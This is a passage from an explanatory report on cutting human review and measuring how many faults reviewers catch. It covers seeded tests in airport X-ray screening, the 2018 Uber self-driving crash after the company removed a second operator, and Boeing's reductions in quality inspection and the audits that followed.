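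The stored images have to cover the threats that matter. The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images. Around 600 of these showed bombs, and every item appeared from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which makes them harder to memorise. A library also needs the right mix of easy and hard cases. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 80% of the faults seeded evenly across easy and hard items, but only about 68% of the real ones.

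The fakes must look real, too. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic, either because the fake was badly placed or angled or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. One example was a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the fakes projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the fakes in bags.

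Unrealistic fakes are probably easier to spot, so they inflate the hit rate, which averaged 88% at this airport. If screeners had caught every unrealistic fake, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been about 82%, a miss rate of 18% rather than the overall 12%. Comparisons between screeners are less affected because everyone sees the same mix. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore trust TIP more for comparing people than for estimating how many real weapons get through, which is the estimate needed to judge whether reducing review is safe.

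Hit rates should also be reported with false-alarm rates. A screener who flagged every bag would score 100%, though the delays would be obvious. A screener who simply began flagging more bags would look more skilled than before. Some systems show complete stored images of bags, including some without threats, so that they can also record false alarms. Staff can vet these images for realism beforehand. This method works only when screeners cannot see the actual bag, as with checked luggage. A 2005 study by Hofer and Schwaninger found that scores from such a system for checked luggage were more reliable than scores for cabin bags. Very high hit rates among the cabin screeners may also explain the difference.

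### How many tests it takes to notice a decline

An organisation that has cut review will want to know whether its catch rate has fallen since. Suppose it runs *n* seeded tests before the cut and *n* after. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

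Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80, tests in each period, and detecting smaller declines takes many more.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeded tests in each period | Bags in each period, with fakes in 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 2,800 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 10,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 38,000 |

The airport that Buser and colleagues studied ran about 820 tests a day across all its screeners, so it could detect a fall of five percentage points by comparing two days of results with another two. The average screener had about 34 tests a month, so detecting the same fall in one person would take more than two and a half years of tests in each period. Pooling a team's results makes small declines visible, but it can hide one weak reviewer among many good ones. The formula also assumes that results are independent, which is not quite true when one person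 supplies many of them, so it is safer to treat these numbers as minimums.

Seeded tests are harder to run in small review operations. In the last row of the earlier table of 10,000 items, reviewers checked 500 items containing about five real faults. Adding 80 seeded faults would make about one item in seven faulty. Finding faults that often would probably make reviewers readier to report them, so the test would overstate the catch rate for ordinary work. The organisation could spread the tests over a longer period, but it would then take longer to discover a problem. It could also seed at the same rate permanently, so that working conditions match test conditions.

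### Time on task

Bainbridge doubted that people could watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. The EU sets a shorter limit for airport screeners, who may not normally review a continuous flow of images for more than 20 minutes and must then stop reviewing for at least 10. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated between four checkpoint positions, usually about every 20 minutes.

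A 20-minute limit may be stricter than necessary. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a 2023 field study, Daniela Buser and three co-authors had airport screeners work sessions of up to 60 minutes over four months. Hit rates held steady when the workload was low or average. Under a high workload, screeners sped up and their hit rate fell as the session went on. The team concluded that regulators should consider allowing 30 or 40 minutes. Kunar and colleagues likewise cite research suggesting that the decline in attention often seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read mammograms, where finding disease is a motive to keep looking.

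These results suggest that an organisation should watch the pace of review as well as the length of a session. If it halves the number of reviewers but cuts the items for review by only a third, each remaining reviewer has a third more to do. A limit on session length would not address that. Seeded tests with recorded times could show whether reviewers miss more when they are busy.

### Whether hidden tests improve detection

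TIP makes threats seem less rare to screeners, so it might improve detection as well as measure it. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including pairs of searchers and forced delays before answering. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

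In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to TIP. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One ordinary image in ten contained a T, and the students received no feedback on these images. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 probe images with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary ones. About half of the students saw the probes scattered through the work, and the rest saw them in a single batch, with targets in half of the images. Both arrangements raised the share of ordinary targets that students found, while false alarms stayed near 2% or below.

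The benefit was narrow. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the probes contained the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary images but no more of the other. The third experiment, which tracked eye movements, helps explain why. Probes raised the hit rate from 68% to about 76%, but when there was no target, students looked at about the same number of items as before. They looked first at shapes that resembled the more common probe. A fourth experiment found a benefit even without feedback on the probes, apparently because students expected more targets. Feedback did help with the letter that seldom appeared in the probes.

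This finding on feedback is compatible with the meta-analysis, because feedback on every image mostly reminds people that there was nothing to find, while feedback on a probe shows them a target.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared inserted cases with double reading, the breast-screening practice in which two radiologists read every scan. A Swedish trial later compared double reading with reading with AI. Having one reader per image would free up time, and Chen and Howe asked whether that time was better used on extra images with known tumours. Their volunteers, who were not radiologists, searched noisy images for letters in one experiment and tumour-like blobs in another. Real targets appeared in 4% of images. With one reader per image, inserted targets raised that to 44%, so about two in every five images were tests.

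With inserted cases, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the letter experiment, they spent about 23 seconds on an image before calling it clear, compared with 13.5 under double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues compared probes with no probes, while Chen and Howe compared them with a second reader, which is a much tougher standard. The letters in the 2026 experiments were also so distinct that students rarely raised false alarms, and any increase would have been hard to see. Chen and Howe's images were more ambiguous, as real scans and bags often are. But their experiments had only 14 initial readers each, so they could easily have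 missed a modest gain. Seeded tests probably help people find faults like the seeded ones but also lead them to raise more false alarms, and neither study shows that the tests can replace a second reader.

TIP also adds far fewer targets than either experiment did. Becker and colleagues used one probe in every six images, compared with one fake in 34 bags at the European airport. They cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not, but note that TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily find out which settings work best. Because weapons vary so much, they also doubt that an airport could show frequent probes of every kind. The same problem would arise with an automated system that can fail in ways nobody has thought to include in the probes.

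### What hidden tests cost

Seeded tests involve some deception, since they work best if reviewers cannot tell which items are fake, but reviewers can still know that the tests exist. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP was monitoring them, and Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the inserted cases because nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. Researchers testing software users also have to choose whether to tell them about the tests, for example when swapping a permission prompt to test the users of an AI agent.

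Lying about the results is harder to defend, and it may not work. Kunar and colleagues showed 60 volunteers mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer, and told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers, twice the supposed average. That group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and it got no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a second experiment, volunteers given false figures about both kinds of error missed just as many cancers and still raised more false alarms. Staff who discovered the lie would also have good reason to distrust honest feedback later.

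False alarms take up time that reviewers could spend on other items. In the earlier example of 1,000 bags, moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one would catch about two more weapons but cause about 127 more unnecessary searches. An airport may gladly accept that. In cancer screening, each false alarm can worry a patient and result in further tests, and in a software team, false alarms may lead people to stop reading warnings. Penalizing screeners for missed tests is likely to make them raise more false alarms too, or look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon.

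Finally, somebody has to remove every seeded fault. TIP makes this easy because the weapon exists only on the screen. A cracked part on a production line or a bug in a program is real and can do harm if it gets out. If reviewers catch 60% of 80 seeded faults, the other 32 will pass as good items. The organisation needs a complete list of the faults, hidden from the reviewers, and someone to remove each fault after the reviewer's decision but before that decision takes effect. If approval takes effect immediately, a seeded test is safe only on a copy of the work.

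## Uber's test cars after the second operator was removed

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to catch the car's mistakes. Until the previous autumn, each car had carried two. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the human reviewer and the machine in unusual detail.

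After Uber removed the second operator, someone still checked every mile, so the review share stayed at 100%, unlike in a factory that moves to sampling and stops checking most items. The change affected the catch rate because it altered how many people were watching and what else they had to do.

### From two operators to one

Before the change, the person in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made tagging simpler. The company told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more test cars.

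The remaining operator had to watch the road and the system, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on the tablet. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only entries that took one or two touches. Each entry still required looking away from the road, which the driver had not needed to do when a second operator recorded the events.

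Some evidence suggests that Uber's system had not earned lighter review. The cars struggled to reach a target of 13 miles without a driver intervening, according to company documents that the New York Times obtained and Gonzalez summarised. Fortune (2018), also citing the Times, reported that Uber removed the second operator despite safety concerns. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, however, wrote in a separate statement that Uber did so partly because "everything was going so well".

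Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives to warn that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers were poorly trained, The Information reported. Miller recommended going back to two operators, according to The Verge Today (2018), and wrote that drivers had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. At that rate, a driver would have taken over about four to eleven times on each lap of the 11-mile test route.

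A rule like Dodge's would almost certainly not have allowed Uber to remove the second operator. A car that needs help once every 13 miles on average has well under a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the next 100 miles without it. Many takeovers are precautions, though, so not every takeover is equivalent to a defective part.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

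| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | First detection, as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her | Looking down |
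| 1.2 | Label changes to "bicycle", in the car's path; one-second hold on emergency braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Hold continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering turns the system off | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

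Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers. Uber therefore knew about a hazard that its software handled badly and relied on the operators to deal with it.

### The automatic braking that Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched off both whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Without any action by a driver, the Volvo's emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before it hit her in the other three.

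Uber had also restricted its system's emergency braking. When the software detected a danger that called for hard braking, it waited one second in case of a false alarm and gave the operator no warning during that time. If it could no longer prevent the collision by then, it did not brake hard to soften the impact.

The delay was probably not the main problem. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at once within those limits would have taken off roughly

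½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

or about 8 mph, and the car would still have hit Herzberg at around 35 mph. Uber had accepted weak emergency braking in exchange for fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to make up the difference. Removing the second operator was riskier because these other protections were already missing.

### The camera facing the operator

A camera inside the car recorded the operator's face. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. Records from the streaming service showed that a television programme was playing throughout the trip. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

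The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nobody had reprimanded her. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. But investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a recording of her before the crash.

Uber said managers spot-checked the videos at random, but admitted that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The company could not produce logs showing whether or when it had checked for phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It recorded only the checks that found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Without the total number of checks, it is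 impossible to tell whether phone use was rare or common.

Removing the second operator probably weakened these checks further. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and these reports prompted most of the checks. An operator working alone had no colleague in the car to notice phone use.

Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Watching five minutes of video of each operator every month would have taken about 21 hours a month in total, or 80 minutes per supervisor. The operator in the crash had been on single-operator duty for almost five months. If she had used her phone on one shift in five, a made-up figure, five monthly checks would have had a 67% chance of including at least one of those shifts.

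Watching recordings can identify a bad habit and keep someone from driving the next week, but interrupting a lapse as it happens requires an alarm in the car. Uber later installed one that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

Even an alarm has to sound quickly to prevent a crash. Police tests showed that the car could slow at 0.92 g, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 70 feet. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake hard at least 1.1 seconds before impact. A chime three seconds into her last look down would have given her about 1.9 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake. A chime after five seconds would have sounded just as she looked up anyway. An alarm might have helped more earlier in the trip. The 26.5-second look came more than 23 minutes before the crash, which was enough time for a supervisor to call her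 in.

### Whether the operator caused the crash

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors at Uber, including poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

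In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts almost all of the Board's analysis but rejects its conclusion. The Board wrote that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and that they do worse when failures are rare. Green argues that the lapse was therefore a predictable result of the job Uber had designed, and that Uber had far more time and resources to prevent it than the operator did. He thinks accident investigators tend to blame the last person who could have acted, and cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which named a human as the cause.

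Green argues persuasively that prevention should have started with Uber. The company had already caught 18 operators using phones, even with few checks, so it had good reason to expect more phone use. The Board's six recommendations, all addressed to organisations, are consistent with this view. But a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Fortune (2019) reported, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, according to Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death*.

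Green's description of the system as highly reliable is hard to reconcile with takeovers every few miles. The operator's attention may still have faded, since she had last taken control about 19 minutes before the crash. But fading attention doesn't fully explain why a phone was streaming before the car reached a public road. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. According to Green, the operator said she was using a messaging app for work.

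Green also claims that looking away made no difference, because very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg even while watching the road. The Board disagreed, calculating that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving a curve, which it did 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from the crash site. That estimate looks cautious, because the Board seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, and a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed. With a stopping distance of about 70 feet, the driver would have had roughly 2.6 seconds before needing to brake. Slowing down without stopping might also have given Herzberg time to get clear, as it did in Volvo's simulations.

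Green objects that Herzberg wore dark clothes and came from an unexpected place, and that the automation had probably slowed the operator's reactions. He cites research suggesting that people may need up to seven seconds to take over. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the driver was expecting her and going 5 mph. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or at least reduced the force of the impact, though it is far from certain that all would have.

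### What the Board recommended and what Uber changed

The Board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to require companies testing automated cars to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports, including the plans for monitoring operators. Reporting was voluntary at the time. Only 16 companies had submitted a report, while 62 held California testing permits. The Board asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

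None of these recommendations set a minimum number of operators or required companies to measure how many failures their operators catch. Pennsylvania's guidance, published after the crash, was more specific and called for either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator in tests above 25 mph.

California requires companies to report how often their automated systems disengage. The NTSB also described a criticism of this rule, which is that a company could reduce the number by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations. An organisation that cuts review whenever the observed error rate falls creates a similar incentive.

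Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two operators per car. At the time of the Board's report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The second operator again did the tagging and also watched the road. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and had operators sign the phone policy separately.

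Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to a different frequency. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. The software now allowed for jaywalkers and kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* reported that the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, urged other developers to set up safety management systems too, without waiting for a crash.

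### How many errors a second operator would have caught

Uber made these changes together, so its later record could not show how much the second operator contributed, and the crash cannot show it either. Suppose the driver looks away 34% of the time and the tagger looks at the laptop half the time. If their lapses are independent, nobody is watching the road 17% of the time. That figure would be higher if both tended to relax on the same quiet stretches, and lower if the driver left her phone alone because someone was sitting beside her. The Board described the second operator partly as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities, and this may have been the greater benefit. A tagger who spotted Herzberg would still have needed time to warn the driver. In Skitka's simulator experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce missed events.

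A proper estimate would need the number of failures that operators caught and missed per mile, with one operator and with two. The Board counted 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, a period that covers both arrangements, but its report does not separate them by crew size or give the miles driven. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. In the other two, the test car hit something. It struck a bent post in one, and in the other the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Those two collisions are too few to compare the arrangements, even if the mileage were known.

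Uber tested trainees with motorised dummies on a closed course. These tests could show whether trainees were able to react to a pedestrian, but Uber had no comparable measure of whether they would still be watching for pedestrians after dozens of laps alone.

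## Boeing's plan to remove quality inspectors

Boeing, like Uber, planned to have one person do work that two people had shared. When a mechanic in a Boeing factory finishes a job, a quality inspector normally checks it and signs off on it. In late 2018 the company told its machinists' union that it would drop thousands of these checks. It had just over 3,000 inspectors around Seattle and planned to cut about 450 positions in 2019 and perhaps as many again in 2020, according to Gates's January 2019 Seattle Times report, *Boeing revamps quality control*.

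### Boeing's argument for fewer inspections

Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, Boeing's vice president of quality, had spent decades in the car industry and wanted to prevent defects instead of finding them afterwards. Engineers redesigned some electrical connectors so that nobody could join the wrong wires. A digital wrench signalled when a nut was tight enough and recorded which ones the mechanic had finished. On the 787, mechanics slid an electronic ribbon between the wing and fuselage. It measured the gap at each of 120 bolts and sent the figures to the shop that made the shims, the thin pieces that fill the gaps. Inspectors checked this work on every aircraft until Boeing's data showed few defects, then checked it only occasionally. Under the wider plan, Gonzalez-Beltran said, they would check some parts once in every 100 or 1,000.

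He said Boeing's data showed that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects. He also argued that mechanics had come to depend on a second person checking their work, and would take more responsibility if they confirmed it themselves. This is plausible, and the dependence he described resembles the complacency of people who rely on an automated aid. Boeing also had a financial motive, since mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector.

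If inspectors catch 87% of defects, though, mechanics would have to leave 87% fewer for Boeing to do as well without inspectors, and checking one part in 100 would hardly change that. Boeing's records showed a 20% fall in defects per aircraft between 2017 and 2018. If mechanics now leave 100 defects, 13 get through with inspectors. After a 20% fall, 80 would get through without inspectors, about six times as many.

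This comparison leaves out some points in Boeing's favor. The company said it was removing checks only where defects were already rare. Mechanics with better tools would also catch some of their own mistakes, and later checks would catch others. If inspectors actually caught only 50% of defects, halving the number of defects would make up for removing the inspectors. But the company-wide 20% fall in defects, even if it was real, could not justify removing them by itself.

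### The dispute over unrecorded defects

In its newspaper, the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), which represents both mechanics and inspectors, accused Boeing of pressing inspectors to have defects fixed without recording them, then using the lower counts to justify fewer inspections to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Several inspectors described this pressure at a union meeting. Another told Gates that some inspectors no longer bothered to write everything up, because engineers could override a defect report if the defect didn't affect "fit, form or function". That would lower the counts even without pressure from managers.

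In December 2018, FAA investigators confirmed a complaint from Boeing's electrical centre in Everett. After inspectors had given final acceptance to wire bundles, employees had reworked them to fix defects and had not recorded the work. The FAA had also confirmed an earlier, similar complaint. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases. The two complaints prove that some repairs went unrecorded, but not that this happened often enough to explain a 20% fall across the company. The union also had an interest in the outcome, since its local president, Jon Holden, said his central concern was jobs.

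The earlier formula for the observed fault rate assumed that inspectors record every fault they find. Without that assumption, it becomes

recorded rate = fault rate × catch rate × share of found faults recorded

Suppose there are 1,000 faults, inspectors catch 87% of them, and they record 95% of those they catch. The company's records then list about 827 faults. If inspectors start recording only 76% of the faults they catch, the records list about 661, which is 20% fewer, even though mechanics make as many faults as before and inspectors catch as many.

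An unrecorded repair may do no harm at first, because the fault has been fixed. It does harm when the company assumes there was no fault because none was recorded, and removes the inspector who was catching such faults. Seeded tests would not reveal this problem unless the organisers also checked whether inspectors recorded the faults they found.

Records can also overstate how much inspection takes place. In 2024 Boeing admitted that employees in South Carolina had falsified inspection records for the join between the 787's wings and body, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing 787 employees falsified inspection records; FAA opens probe* (2024). A defect rate calculated from such records would count uninspected work as having passed.

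In both cases, the records came from people who might gain from a particular result. A manager wants the numbers to fall, and an inspector may want to avoid an argument or protect a job. Evidence collected for another purpose is harder to distort. The manager of the 787 wing join said his team hardly ever had to reorder a shim. A shim that doesn't fit needs replacing whether or not an inspector reports it, so order records would have supported that change better than defect counts.

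### The audit that fell short

Boeing also had a more independent check, in which auditors from a separate department watched mechanics do a random sample of jobs. Some types of work needed fewer inspections as long as enough of the sampled jobs passed. In the last three months of 2018, the auditors watched 1,200 of 60,000 "Bond and Ground" jobs on the 747, 767 and 777. These jobs give static electricity and lightning a safe path through the aircraft. Mechanics did 93% of the sampled jobs correctly, short of the required 95%, according to Gates in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*.

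Boeing's spokesman said the system had "worked as designed" because it had found a problem that the company could now address. Inspectors replied that the result showed why somebody should check every job as mechanics completed it. Both views have some merit. The shortfall was very unlikely to be chance, since a process that met the 95% standard would produce a result this poor well under 1% of the time. Boeing also required inspectors to resume checking these jobs until ten aircraft in a row met the standard, much like the factory plans that return to full inspection after a defect.

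But a failure rate of 7% implies about 4,200 faulty jobs among the 60,000, and the auditors saw only about 84 of them. Mechanics may work more carefully with an auditor beside them, in which case the true rate was higher. Boeing said later checks would ensure that every aircraft met requirements before delivery. At the production rates of the time, the extra inspections would last 60 working days for ten 777s and 400 for ten 747s, while Boeing was planning to cut nearly a third of its inspectors.

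The audit shows that overall defect counts could fall while an important process missed its target. It doesn't settle the argument about recording, because it covered only one type of work and Gates gives no earlier pass rate for comparison.

### How much of the plan Boeing carried out

Boeing removed inspections, although the best-known figures come from its union, the IAM. According to Tully (2024), in *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union*, the IAM says Boeing cut 3,200 inspections from each 737 MAX between 2017 and 2019, reducing the total by about 22%, from 14,300 to around 11,000. Boeing also stopped most in-person checks of shims across its aircraft programmes. The union says Boeing also dropped checks of precisely drilled holes and many final tests of systems such as engines and rudders.

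Gonzalez-Beltran said in 2019 that the FAA "endorse and understand this". Yet the agency had sent him three letters in November 2017 objecting to similar changes, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). In one, the agency told him that replacing inspections with "verifications" based on data was "not acceptable". Boeing promised in January 2018 to revise the relevant documents.

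In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review the removed checks and take objections to the FAA. The committee filed four complaints covering ten cases in late 2020, and in May 2021 the FAA found violations in all of them. The FAA also found that Boeing had no written process for deciding whether removing a mandatory inspection was justified.

Accounts of the job losses conflict. Boeing said in January 2024 that it "did not reduce" the 900 roles and had reinstated any checks it removed (Gates, 2024, *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*). But the IAM had announced in 2021 that Boeing was recalling many laid-off inspectors. A May 2021 news report, quoted in the blog post *Boeing Still Can’t Build Planes, Part 4⁹*, said Boeing had laid off up to 900 inspectors in 2019. The union could not say how many had left or returned.

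In *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote that Boeing had eliminated 900 inspectors. They relied on their own earlier memo, which cited the 2019 newspaper report of the plan, so this is not separate evidence that Boeing carried out the plan. Most likely, some inspectors lost their jobs but the full cut never happened. Even those losses may have had other causes. The IAM lost about 6,000 Boeing members between 2019 and 2021, when regulators had grounded the 737 MAX and the pandemic had stopped most air travel.

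It is also unclear whether Boeing restored all the inspections it had removed. The FAA told Senate staff that the company had corrected the problems in the 2021 letter, but a whistleblower said some processes still had no quality inspection. Elizabeth Lund, who became Boeing's head of quality for commercial aircraft, told accident investigators "we have undone it" and said she did not think the company had properly considered all the risks. The FAA took no action on aircraft that non-quality staff had inspected and Boeing had already delivered.

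None of these accounts includes a before-and-after count of escaped errors. In 2020 Boeing began finding gaps in 787 fuselages, and it delivered almost none of the planes from that autumn until August 2022. The removal of shim inspections is an obvious possible cause, but neither Gates nor Tully establishes when workers built the faulty joins or whether an inspector would have caught them.

### The missing bolts and the 2024 audits

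On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the panel were missing, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Factory workers had opened the panel the previous September to repair rivets, without the required paperwork. They closed it the next day, when none of the specialists for that job was working. Because nobody had documented the work, no inspector checked it.

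This does not show that the 2019 plan caused the accident. Boeing says it had already reinstated the removed checks and had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than at the pre-pandemic peak. More inspectors would probably not have helped if nobody told them there was a job to inspect. An FAA manager told the NTSB that the earlier cuts "could have been impactful", but that is an opinion about what was possible. The accident has more in common with the wire bundles in Everett, where employees also reworked a finished item without a record.

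After the accident, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing 737 MAX production at Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. They gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one to two weeks, and alleged 97 violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. By a different measure, Boeing failed 33 of the 89 aspects of production that the FAA reviewed at the company's Renton factory, according to *Boeing promises to work with employees to correct quality lapses* (Koenig, 2024).

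In one shop, machinists stamped a quality record themselves because the shop had no inspector. The FAA separately told Senate staff that employees in some parts-making and sub-assembly work near Seattle and in Salt Lake City were allowed to inspect their own work. The agency acknowledged an apparent conflict of interest but said the arrangement could work with the right training and surveillance.

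Some of the findings support Boeing's old argument about responsibility. One mechanic could not take a required measurement but marked the job complete anyway, because it "gets checked at the final door check". Another measured a gap with a piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet, and said he had used it for at least three years. A quality inspector had seen him use this unapproved tool but had not put an end to it, and a second check is less useful when both people accept the same bad habit.

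The audit found serious weaknesses but could not show whether quality had declined since 2019, because there was no equivalent earlier audit. The audit also followed years of staff turnover. In a survey of about 2,100 Boeing manufacturing staff that May, only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. The same pressure could discourage people from recording defects.

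### Inspection at Boeing in 2026

Boeing has moved back towards having a second person check the work. It added inspections after the accident, along with weekly compliance checks of every work team in Renton. Its quality organisation must now assess the risks before it assigns an inspection to production staff, and the result needs a second approval. However, a 2024 revision of Boeing's instructions allows an authorised inspector to rely on measurements taken by a mechanic or by specialised equipment.

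The FAA, meanwhile, has reduced its own role in the final check. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which declare each new aircraft safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA saw "comparable production quality findings" from the two, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). The FAA restored Boeing's full authority on 20 July 2026.

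This was a better test than comparing defect counts before and after a cut. If the aircraft were equally good in both sets of weeks and both groups recorded what they found, similar findings imply similar catch rates, even though nobody knows the true number of faults. But both groups could have missed the same faults. Factory staff could also predict whose week it was, and if they prepared aircraft more carefully for the FAA, similar findings could mean that Boeing caught a smaller share of the faults.

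The test also covered only the end of production, while the 2019 plan mostly affected checks during assembly. The FAA says it will keep inspecting and auditing the production lines and focus more on finding risks early. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it delivers aircraft from a new 737 line.

Boeing is trying to raise 737 MAX production from 42 to 47 aircraft a month while preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial workforce, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). If inspectors are among those who leave, Boeing will have fewer people to bring back when an audit fails. In November 2026, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general began an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and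 their suppliers.

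## Mammography with one reader in place of two

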